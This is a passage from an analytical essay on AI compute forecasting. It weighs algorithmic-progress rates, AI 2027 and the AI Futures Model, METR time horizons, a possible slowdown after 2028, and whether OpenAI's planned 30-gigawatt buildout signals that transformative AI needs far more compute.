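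No model in 2026 can do all cognitive work, so a rate of 60 and Davidson's main figure can't both be right, nor can a rate of 6 and his lower alternative. The second conflict remains even if the largest run used only 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Davidson's threshold for a fifth of cognitive tasks is harder to judge, because it depends on what organisations could hand over to AI within a year, and most haven't tried.

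The evidence is a little weaker for Cotra's anchors because a transformative model would take time to change the economy. Still, it is hard to believe that companies already have a model that meets her median requirement and haven't noticed. So sustained progress of 20-fold a year or more towards new abilities seems incompatible with her estimate.

MIRI measured its rates only from 2023 to 2025, so it is unfair to apply them to the whole period since 2020. If methods instead improved threefold a year until 2023 and 16- to 60-fold a year after that, Astra's run would be equivalent to 1.5 × 10³² to 8 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. At the top of that range, it would have passed the genome anchor as well as the short-horizon one.

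Anyone who believes that frontier progress is very fast must therefore also believe that the requirement is high. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the requirements that first come within OpenAI's reach from 2026 to 2030 range from about 7 × 10³¹ to 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP at 2020 methods. If they improve threefold a year, the range is 10³⁰ to 5 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's median falls only within the sixfold range.

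## How much compute do short-timeline forecasts assume?

*AI 2027*, the best-known short-timeline forecast, assumes that a great deal of compute arrives early. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. By then, OpenBrain has put about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP into its most powerful model. The central estimate for OpenAI's largest training run of 2030 is the same.

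Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't derive their dates from that figure. Like most people who expect powerful AI soon, they extrapolate from what models can already do and assume that automated research will speed up further progress. Such forecasts usually start with a measurement by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

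METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. A month of work is about eight doublings longer, so at 218 days per doubling, models would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release. The calculation does not include a FLOP estimate. METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, with more work on algorithms making up part of the loss. It also expected AI to speed up the trend by taking over much of AI research once models could handle tasks of tens of hours.

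The measured time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the time horizon for large, easy-to-check software tasks is around 20 times the figure for METR's tasks. A forecaster therefore has to decide which tasks matter for AI research as well as how long they need to be.

### The compute in AI 2027

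The scenario's compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025). It projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips become 1.35 times as efficient and manufacturers make 1.65 times as many. Packaging and memory are the main limits on production. The leading company's share of the total also grows, so its own compute increases 3.4-fold a year. It ends 2027 with 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 gigawatts.

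In the last quarter of 2027, OpenBrain uses 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 22 percent for generating training data, 20 percent for training runs and 13 percent for serving customers. Running the AI researchers takes only 6 percent, and monitoring takes the remaining 4 percent.

The share for experiments rises from 4 percent in 2024, when Dean thinks OpenAI used 40 percent of its compute for training. Epoch AI attributes only about 7 percent of that year's compute spending to final training runs and most of the rest to other research. The figures differ partly because Dean's training category includes attempts to scale up that may never have led to a released model. But if experiments already use most of OpenAI's research compute, the company can't increase their share ninefold, as OpenBrain does.

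OpenBrain trains its main model from April 2026 to March 2027 with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It then improves the same model in two more stages of 10²⁸ FLOP each, mostly with reinforcement learning. The total is 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁸ in the 8-bit arithmetic assumed for OpenAI's 2030 run.

| | AI 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2024 (H100-equivalents) | 460,000 | 386,000 |
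| Average compute in 2025 | 1 million | About 1.1 million |
| Average compute in 2026 | 4 million | 2.5 million at known sites in November, perhaps 4 million judging by spending |
| Capacity at the end of 2027 | About 10 GW | Company forecast: low double digits of GW |
| Largest model by autumn 2026 (8-bit FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ (GPT-6 Astra, pretraining only) |
| Largest model by the end of 2027 (8-bit FLOP) | 8 × 10²⁸ | 5 × 10²⁷ (400,000 chips for 100 days) |

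By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's fleet kept pace with the scenario through 2025. The evidence for 2026 conflicts. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At the 2025 price of roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year, that would rent 3.8 gigawatts, or 3.5 to 4 million H100-equivalents. Known sites account for much less, so OpenAI either has a lot of capacity that outsiders haven't located or is paying more per gigawatt.

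OpenAI's forecast for the end of 2027 is at least as ambitious as the scenario. Epoch AI says the forecast could mean 12 gigawatts, which would require capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year. But most of the large sites are due in late 2028. If they open on time, OpenAI will have about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, a year later than OpenBrain does in the scenario. A one-year delay in opening the sites would increase the lag to two years.

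The training runs have fallen much further behind. Astra took about a sixth as much compute as the model that OpenBrain finishes in February 2026. OpenBrain trains that model for about eight months on 40 percent of its compute, while OpenAI probably trained Astra for three or four months on a seventh of its fleet or less. The shorter run and the smaller share of compute account for practically the whole difference. The estimate for Astra covers only pretraining, so counting post-training may also close some of the gap.

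The scenario's compute in 2027 also depends on the AI progress that the compute is supposed to explain. OpenBrain earns $140 billion that year, which pays for about $100 billion of compute. When readers called the revenue implausible, the scenario's forecasters agreed that it wasn't a good median forecast unless you assumed AI as capable as the scenario describes. They added that OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead, so lower revenue at OpenAI wouldn't necessarily contradict the forecast.

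### Effective compute in the later model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues argue that benchmark performance is now better evidence of the compute requirement than a comparison with the brain, so they state the requirement in effective compute and work backwards from task length.

The procedure has four steps. They fit a curve that relates effective compute to METR's time horizon. They choose the task length at which AI could replace a company's programmers. The curve gives the effective compute for that length, and a simulation then estimates when the leading company will have it. In the simulation, software efficiency is the factor that turns training compute into effective compute, and it improves as follows:

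Yearly growth in software efficiency ∝ research effort / (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β makes further gains harder as software improves. Research effort is the number of useful experiments multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiments take both programming and compute, and more of one only partly makes up for a shortage of the other. Compute also has diminishing returns, so ten times as much counts as only about 4.5 times as much.

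A company's chips therefore contribute through training runs, experiments, and running the AI programmers. The model keeps the share for each use fixed. When asked why companies wouldn't adjust the shares to get the best result, the modellers said they hadn't had time to work this out and expected it to matter less than other things.

In most simulations, better software contributes more than bigger training runs. The modellers estimate that effective compute grew about 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. More training compute explains a factor of ten at most. Better methods would have to account for the remaining factor of 1,000 in less than two and a half years, or about 17-fold a year.

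That figure is far above the usual measurements of algorithmic progress, but it is in a different unit. The modellers infer effective compute from what models can do, so the figure includes all gains from better data and reasoning. The requirement is in the same unit, so it isn't low either.

With Lifland's median settings, the new model initially put the arrival of a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old model. This milestone is slightly more demanding than replacing a company's programmers. About two years of the delay come from expecting less help from AI before then, and one year from other parameter changes. Slower growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and treating experiment compute as a separate input adds about another. Compute assumptions therefore account for somewhat less than two of the five years.

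### What changed in 2026

The model's first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the faster trend that began in 2024, so the two forecasters reduced their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

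Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he required an AI to complete with 80 percent reliability from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone shortens his forecast by about six months. Neither he nor Lifland cited new information about data centres.

Choosing a task length was still the model's weakest step. Nobody knows whether an automated coder needs to handle tasks that take a month or a century, or whether any finite length is enough. Each doubling may also be easier than the last, because an AI that can manage a ten-year project probably doesn't need many new skills for a twenty-year one. A critic found that varying this one parameter could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

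The AI Futures Project responded in August 2026 by adding two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo thinks AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

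The evidence on today's uplift is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, but employees may exaggerate. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the forecast arrival of the automated coder by only about a year.

All three methods gave similar dates, and the overall forecasts moved slightly earlier. This agreement should add only a little confidence, because all three extrapolate the same recent period of fast progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may also have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

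The August update kept the compute projections from December 2025, although Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, now expected more spending on data centres. It made compute matter more after the automated coder arrives. A company must now train a model with the improved methods before it benefits from better software, whereas in the earlier version it benefited immediately. This change makes very fast progress less likely.

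According to the same update, AI has progressed 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. Training compute appears to have fallen much further behind the scenario. If the estimate for Astra is roughly right, companies have needed less training compute for their progress than Dean expected, probably because more of that progress came from reasoning methods and better data.

### What if compute grows more slowly?

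Extrapolating task length hides an assumption that its causes will keep growing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the assumption explicit. Their model relates task length to compute as follows:

Task length ∝ (training compute × algorithmic efficiency)^0.45

If methods stay the same, ten times as much training compute lets AI complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. But experiments also use compute, and in their model, experiments improve the algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency rises almost in proportion to experiment compute, ten times as much compute for both training and experiments lets AI complete tasks nearly eight times as long. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of task length.

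Whitfill and colleagues tested the first part on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share a training method. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families. Correcting for how well each model balanced size against data raised this to 95 percent. They call this limited evidence because it comes from only two families and the gains level off a little at the top. The slope suggests that an OpenAI run in 2030 nearly 60 times the size of Astra's would by itself let a model complete tasks about six times as long. Any further increase would have to come from better methods.

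The forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending to 2030, published by The Information in September 2025. In this projection, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. The forecast has models completing month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If compute does level off, even week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability come seven years late instead of two.

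If the model includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of task length by 45 percent instead of 50. The result depends mainly on the assumption that AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of experiment compute. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. In the AI Futures Model, extra labour helps at least somewhat, which is one reason it estimates that slower growth in compute and staff would cause a delay of only about a year.

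The study's dates now look too late because it assumes an initial doubling time of seven months. At four months per doubling, the eight doublings from o1's 39 minutes to a month would take 32 months and end around August 2027, before OpenAI's compute growth is due to slow. Year-long tasks would follow about 14 months later at 50 percent reliability, and later still at the 80 percent that Kokotajlo requires. A slowdown around 2028 would therefore barely delay month-long tasks, but it could still delay the automated coder.

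### After 2028

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and scaling, expects in *Slowdown After 2028* that funding will limit growth in training compute from around 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. He also expects natural text to run short around then, and he saw signs that reasoning training mostly brings out abilities the underlying model already has. After the slowdown, repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. If models trained with the compute available around 2030 don't cross the crucial thresholds, the next comparable increase could therefore be decades away. This concentrates the chance of a breakthrough in the scaling that remains before the slowdown.

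Dean's forecast also implies a slowdown after 2027, when a shortage of silicon wafers cuts growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving at the same rate, annual production of compute would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Nesov questioned some of the forecast's hardware details. Dean replied that he had written the forecast before he knew of Nvidia's plans for Rubin Ultra, but that by that point in the scenario automated research was already changing which chips OpenBrain wanted.

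The AI Futures Project likewise told a reader that growth in compute and staff slows the further ahead its model projects. Accordingly, less probability is added per year in the later years of the forecasts. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by mid-2027, 50 percent by mid-2032 and 90 percent by 2085, which is about 8 percentage points a year until 2032 and less than 1 a year afterwards. Halstead's estimates in August follow the same pattern, with a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and only another 20 points over the next five years. Nesov and the short-timeline forecasters largely agree about this slowdown, and differ more over how likely the scaling before 2030 is to be enough.

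Nesov's funding argument has weakened because Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, although the AI Futures Project expects growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. His doubts about reasoning training also look less convincing now that AI can often complete very large programming tasks when the results are easy to check. His doubts may still apply to work that is hard to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

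Kokotajlo raised a related worry that the recent trend may not last. Companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly in 2024, which may explain why task lengths started to grow faster. Once reinforcement learning makes up most of a training run's compute, companies can expand it only as fast as the run itself. In December 2025 he therefore expected progress to slow towards its long-run average rate. Progress over the following months was closer to the faster trend, but the slowdown may still come later than he expected.

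### How much compute for which milestone?

In April, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was mid-2028, and Lifland's was mid-2030. If OpenAI's largest training run grows 2.7-fold a year from Astra's, it will reach about 10²⁸ FLOP by the first date and 6 × 10²⁸ by the second. So if OpenAI is typical of the leading company, the two forecasters expect an automated coder with runs roughly 6 to 40 times the size of Astra's. A single 2-gigawatt campus could handle the smaller run, while the larger one is close to the central estimate for OpenAI's whole 2030 plan.

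An automated coder is much narrower than transformative AI. It replaces programmers at an AI company, but people may still choose the experiments. Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance within three. In the AI Futures Project's median case, improvements in research taste aren't enough to keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 percent longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations. In some of the others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence arrives only after compute increases.

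The definition of an automated coder includes the cost of running it, so a model that works only in a demonstration doesn't count. A reader described a world in which the technology exists in 2031 but is too expensive to use until 2035. One of the modellers replied that they would date the automated coder to 2035 and call the 2031 version a very expensive imitation.

Short-timeline forecasts assume that the AI works mainly inside one company. In Dean's projection for the end of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses 6 percent of its compute to run about 600,000 copies of its AI, each thinking around 40 times as fast as a person. If OpenBrain stopped all training and experiments and used all its chips to run copies, it would have the equivalent of about 400 million people, a ninth of the world's workforce. Even that assumes automated research has already made the models much smaller and more efficient.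 Transforming the economy would take far more chips than automating AI research, so someone can expect an automated coder in 2028 and still expect demand for compute to keep growing long afterwards.

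## Does the buildout make sense only if transformative AI needs much more compute?

Probably not. OpenAI would have good reasons to want 30 gigawatts in 2030 even if it expected to train transformative AI two years earlier, and its sales forecasts alone could account for most of the plan. The argument to the contrary goes like this:

1. If OpenAI could train transformative AI with the capacity it will have in 2027 or 2028, it wouldn't need the capacity arriving in 2030 to train it.
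2. OpenAI is buying the 2030 capacity, and companies don't pay for capacity they don't expect to need.
3. So OpenAI expects transformative AI to need more compute than it will have in 2027 or 2028.

When OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had just matched some leading models with much less computation. Some commentators reasoned that if the compute needed for training was falling that much, a plan to keep buying it until 2029 had to be mistaken or insincere. If transformative AI arrived quickly, the decisive events would be over before anyone could use the chips bought in 2029.

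Weeks later, others drew a similar conclusion from the opposite news, that Microsoft, which supplied much of OpenAI's compute, was giving up data-centre leases. They argued that Microsoft had to know how much compute OpenAI planned to use, and was unlikely to cut back if OpenAI expected human-level AI by 2027. According to Fortune (2025), the analysts who had reported the cuts had a simpler explanation, that OpenAI was moving to other suppliers such as Oracle. They considered the effect on demand for data centres "net neutral". SemiAnalysis reported that the leasing slowdown would matter only from 2027, and that a freeze on 1.5 gigawatts of Microsoft's own near-term projects was more important.

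If building more and building less both count as evidence of a high compute requirement, it's hard to see what OpenAI could do that would count as evidence of a low one. The two readings are consistent only if the evidence is a change in timing, with capacity moving from earlier years to later ones. But OpenAI replaced at least some of the capacity Microsoft dropped, so Microsoft's cuts are weak evidence of when OpenAI wanted its compute.

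### How much a bigger fleet adds

Even if OpenAI were buying capacity only to train transformative AI, the buildout would imply at most that OpenAI expects to need roughly one order of magnitude more compute. Its largest run in 2030, at about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, would be roughly 16 times larger than one it might manage in 2027 and 4 times larger than one on a single campus that opens in late 2028.

That wouldn't contradict the short-timeline forecasters, since *AI 2027* already assumes a model trained with as much compute as OpenAI's 2030 run.

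A compute requirement far beyond OpenAI's 2030 capacity doesn't explain the purchase either. If transformative AI needs a hundred times more compute than OpenAI can use in 2030, the chips it installs that year won't train it, and they will be obsolete before anyone has enough compute to do so. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Romeo Dean, who wrote the compute forecast for *AI 2027*, assume in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that chips are worthless after three years. OpenAI could put new chips in the buildings, which last 12 to 20 years, but chips make up 60 to 70 percent of the cost. Training transformative AI is therefore a strong reason to buy chips for 2030 only if it needs more compute than OpenAI's 2028 fleet can supply but no more than its 2030 fleet can, which is a fairly narrow range.

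### A trained model still has to run

The argument's first premise is true, but it covers only training. A company that trained transformative AI in 2028 would also need chips to run it.

The mixed fleet expected in 2030 peaks at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt of total power, so OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would peak at about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP/s. Dividing by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, gives about 120 million brain-equivalents. If the 30 gigawatts are IT power rather than total power, the figure is about 170 million.

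This compares only speed, and a chip as fast as a brain does nothing useful without the right software, so the result doesn't mean that OpenAI would have 100 million artificial people. Carlsmith's main range for the brain is also so wide that the total could be anywhere from about a million to more than 10 billion. Chip fleets also run below their peak speed, and at 30 percent utilisation the estimate of 120 to 170 million falls to 36 to 50 million.

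Those copies could work around the clock, about four times as long as a person with a full-time job. If each were as capable as a person, they would supply as much labour as 150 to 210 million people, or 4 to 6 percent of the world's workforce. There would still be far more work than 30 gigawatts of copies could do.

The price would also be attractive. OpenAI pays roughly $13 billion a year to rent a gigawatt, or about $8,000 a year for each brain-equivalent and less than $2,000 for the labour of one full-time worker. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, as Cotra assumed for a transformative model, the cost per worker would be about $19,000. That is above the world's average labour income of about $14,000 but well below a typical salary in a rich country. On these numbers, success in 2028 would raise the value of a gigawatt in 2030.

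Transformative AI might soon find ways to run itself on far fewer chips, but a model that needs a tenth as much compute can also do ten times as much work on the same chips. With more than 90 percent of the world's labour still to compete for, OpenAI would more likely sell the extra work than switch the chips off. Patel and Dean sketch a scenario in which AI automation pushes economic growth to 30 percent a year by 2035, investment in AI speeds up as the economy booms, and the leading company is adding a gigawatt every week by 2036.

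The objection is harder to answer if the first company to build transformative AI gains such a large lead that its earlier orders no longer matter. But OpenAI couldn't count on that outcome when it signed its contracts, and it would need a lot of compute to exploit the lead.

### Ordering before the answer is known

OpenAI also has to order capacity before it knows what it will need. Patel and Dean estimate that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Stargate sites are taking closer to three. If OpenAI waited until 2028 to see whether its training runs had worked, a new site would open in 2030 or 2031.

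As a simplified example, suppose OpenAI must decide in 2027 whether to order a gigawatt that will open in 2030 and cost $13 billion a year in rent. It thinks there is a 70 percent chance that by 2030 it will already have trained transformative AI on older capacity. To favor the argument, suppose the new gigawatt would be worth only $8 billion a year in that case, less than its rent. In the other 30 percent of cases, OpenAI needs the gigawatt for the decisive training run, and it is worth $40 billion a year.

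Expected value = 0.7 × $8 billion + 0.3 × $40 billion = $17.6 billion

That is $4.6 billion more than the rent, so OpenAI should order the gigawatt even though it will probably be a waste of money. It should decline only if it is more than 84 percent sure that the older capacity will be enough. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the gigawatt were worth only $25 billion in the second case, OpenAI would barely break even.

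The right to cancel makes ordering more attractive. If OpenAI could pay $2 billion to cancel the gigawatt once it knew it had succeeded, its expected gain from ordering would rise to $6.7 billion, and it should order unless it was more than 93 percent sure of succeeding without it.

OpenAI seems to value that kind of flexibility. Its April 2026 account of Stargate said that financing could change but that capacity had to arrive in a way that "preserves flexibility as technology and demand evolve". The Ohio lease limits what OpenAI pays in advance, and part of the 30 gigawatts isn't under contract. Altman has also warned chipmakers that several of them may be planning around the same orders from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fakti's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. So the second premise overstates how much OpenAI has committed to buy.

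OpenAI has also openly bought spare capacity. The Decoder describes a plan to spend $100 billion over five years on reserve servers, on top of about $350 billion for ordinary rented capacity. The reserve would cover sudden jumps in usage and help train future models. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company often had to delay products or hold back features because it lacked compute.

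Patel and Dean write that other AI developers and cloud companies have also repeatedly wanted more compute than they had planned for. They calculate that if the industry prepares for demand to grow 30 percent a year over five years and it grows 40 percent a year instead, the industry will have to find another 20 gigawatts in 2030.

Excess capacity would also be expensive, because unused chips lose value quickly. According to Fortune, Altman told reporters in Texas that he expected "booms and busts" but was confident about growth over OpenAI's planning period. He may be wrong, but a company can expect that growth without having decided how much compute transformative AI needs.

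### The ordinary commercial case

OpenAI expects its revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to a company presentation that the Financial Times saw and CNA (2026) summarised. That is growth of about 77 percent a year. Over those five years, it expects to spend $856 billion on compute, slightly more than its forecast revenue of $840 billion.

The revenue forecast explains much of the planned capacity. Tom's Hardware compares Friar's revenue figures for 2023 to 2025 with OpenAI's capacity. Revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion, and capacity grew roughly in step, so OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt each year. At that ratio, $350 billion of revenue would correspond to about 35 gigawatts, a little more than OpenAI is aiming for.

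Revenue per gigawatt has probably risen since. Annualised revenue of $50 billion on the 2.5 gigawatts at known sites is $20 billion per gigawatt, and at that rate $350 billion of revenue would need only about 17 gigawatts. If OpenAI has 3.8 gigawatts, as its reported spending suggests, it would need about 27. All three results fall between the middle case for 2030 and slightly above OpenAI's aim, and none of them assumes anything about transformative AI.

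The comparison is rough because the fleet includes chips for research as well as for customers. The close match in past years also doesn't show that compute caused the revenue, since OpenAI may have bought as much compute as its sales and fundraising allowed. Friar makes the stronger claim that with more compute, OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster.

OpenAI could plausibly earn $350 billion without transforming the economy. Patel and Dean point out that if the world's 27 million software engineers each used a $1,000-a-month AI service that doubled their productivity, it would bring in $324 billion a year. Most of the economy would stay as it was. OpenAI would have to share that market with Anthropic and others, so it would also need customers outside software engineering.

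Recent results give mixed support to the forecast. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the previous quarter and almost three times the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Growth then seems to have stalled. Reports in September put annualised revenue near $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected this to $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

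PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. OpenAI forecasts that it will use up $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported a forecast of $115 billion through 2029, which OpenAI made before its latest computing deals. The commercial plan could easily fail, but a forecast can explain why OpenAI ordered the capacity even if it later proves too optimistic.

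OpenAI mostly explains its buildout by pointing to customers. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the company said every dollar it invests in infrastructure goes to serving the people and businesses that rely on ChatGPT. That can't be literally true, since OpenAI spent far more on research compute than on inference in 2024. After the November elections, Friar said OpenAI would keep expanding to meet customer demand, according to The Indian Express. In September, a person familiar with OpenAI's figures said the company was still "very short" of compute, according to a New York Times report cited by 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

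A company raising money has reasons to describe its spending as a response to demand, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. But OpenAI has also been looking for very small sites, which makes the shortage easier to believe, because a company with spare chips would have little reason to bother with them.

Competition is another motive for the buildout. Anthropic earned about $17 billion in the third quarter, well ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI has told investors that its larger supply of compute is an advantage over Anthropic. OpenAI would want that advantage however far away transformative AI was.

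### Would only AGI pay for it?

The investor David Cahn draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same spending. In his 2025 essay *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, he argues that only artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work, could justify the investments companies were proposing for the coming decade. On this view, a company that builds on such a scale must expect AGI soon enough to pay for the data centres. That would mean it thinks the capacity it is buying could be enough to reach AGI.

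Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Fortune (2025) something close to this: "The fundamental bet is that AGI is possible." He added that performance kept improving predictably as companies trained bigger models on more chips.

Cahn argues that total spending implied a rising probability of AGI while prominent researchers were becoming less optimistic. Among other evidence, he cites the modest improvement in GPT-5 and the limits of internet text as training data. He doesn't conclude that AGI is near, and he thinks the spending could delay it by drawing researchers out of universities and concentrating money on one method, which would be a mistake if AGI turns out to need new science.

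Some of that evidence looks weaker now, because models improved quickly in 2026 and the AI Futures Project's forecasters brought forward their dates for automated coding. But Cahn's point about spending depends on whether revenue from ordinary products can pay for the data centres, not on whether progress slowed in 2025.

He was writing about proposals for 100 or even 250 gigawatts. At $13 billion per gigawatt, 250 gigawatts would cost more than $3 trillion a year to rent, and it is hard to imagine chatbots and coding tools earning that much. OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would cost about $390 billion a year, close to the roughly $400 billion that Google and Meta together earn from advertising. A reader of Cahn's essay suggested that AI might raise world output by 3 percent, or about $3.3 trillion a year. AI companies would keep only part of that gain, but a tenth of it would cover most of OpenAI's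 rent.

So Cahn's argument is persuasive for the largest proposals but not for OpenAI's plan. He also considers the explanation that companies are stockpiling compute because it will be valuable whatever happens, but finds it weak because chips lose value so fast. That is a fair objection to buying chips years early, but a weaker one to leasing sites whose chips will arrive shortly before OpenAI uses them.

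### How much the plan should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the plan as evidence. Start with the odds that OpenAI expects a high requirement, meaning more compute than it will have by 2028, rather than a low one. Then multiply by how much likelier the plan would be if OpenAI expected a high requirement:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the plan if OpenAI expects a high requirement / chance of the plan if it expects a low one)

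The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two chances. A plan that would be likely in both cases is poor evidence for either. The table starts from even odds and uses illustrative numbers.

| View of the evidence | Chance of the evidence if OpenAI expects a low requirement | Chance if it expects a high requirement | New probability of a high requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan almost as likely either way | 60% | 70% | 54% |
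| The original argument | 10% | 70% | 88% |
| Cahn's reasoning | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| OpenAI reserves 10 GW for one training run in 2030 | 2% | 20% | 91% |

The first row seems closest to the truth. A company with a low compute estimate would still want the capacity for customers, for running its new models and as insurance. OpenAI would be slightly more likely to plan this much capacity if its estimate were high, because it would then have one more use for capacity that arrives late. But someone who finds Cahn persuasive could reasonably think the plan slightly more likely under a low estimate. The second row is right only if a company expecting success by 2028 would rarely plan 30 gigawatts for 2030, and OpenAI's revenue forecast alone makes that hard to believe.

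Anyone who already expected fast growth should have been even less impressed by the announcement. *Stargate AI-1* quotes Yusuf Mahmood, who noted that spending $500 billion by 2029 was consistent with Epoch AI's estimates from the previous year of how far scaling could continue.

OpenAI could be wrong about how much compute transformative AI needs, so its plan is weaker evidence about the actual requirement than about what OpenAI expects. Suppose OpenAI is right 70 percent of the time, whether it expects a high or a low requirement. If the plan raises the chance that OpenAI expects a high requirement from 50 to 54 percent, it raises the chance that the requirement is high from 50 to only about 51.5 percent. OpenAI knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models, but nobody has trained transformative AI, so 70 percent may be too high.

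### Evidence that would count for more

The delivery dates are more informative than the total capacity. A company confident that its 2028 capacity would be enough for transformative AI should pay a large premium for a gigawatt in 2027 and much less for one in 2031. OpenAI is seeking both early and late capacity. It told investors it expected more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, and it has leased an Ohio campus that won't be finished until 2032. A premium for early delivery well above what customers would pay for the extra service would suggest that OpenAI expects something important to happen soon, but the prices aren't public.

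The share of capacity reserved for training would also be strong evidence, as the last row of the table illustrates. Customer demand would be a difficult way to explain ten gigawatts set aside for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated the split for 2024 from reported spending, but training and inference are becoming harder to separate. Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate team, said models should now be "constantly running" and learning at the same time, according to Muppidi. "Let's stop talking about training versus inference," he said when Oracle's Clay Magouyrk asked how OpenAI divided its compute.

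Hardware may be easier to interpret than OpenAI's accounts. Extremely fast links between distant campuses would suggest a very large training run, while chips specialised for inference suggest that the capacity is meant for running models. 鲍 and 张 report that Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI designed for inference, in its 2027 financial year. Nvidia's chips can handle both training and inference, so the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia-based capacity that OpenAI has committed to build by 2030 reveal little about how it will divide its compute between the two.

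OpenAI's revenue forecast may be better evidence of its timelines than its planned gigawatts are. The $350 billion it expects in 2030 is about 0.7 percent of what the world pays for labour, and it implies slower growth than OpenAI has had so far. A company sure of having transformative AI by 2028 might forecast much more. But it might also choose a lower figure that investors would believe, and businesses could take years to adopt the technology. The forecast is therefore modest evidence that OpenAI isn't counting on an early transformation of the economy, but it doesn't show whether compute is the reason.
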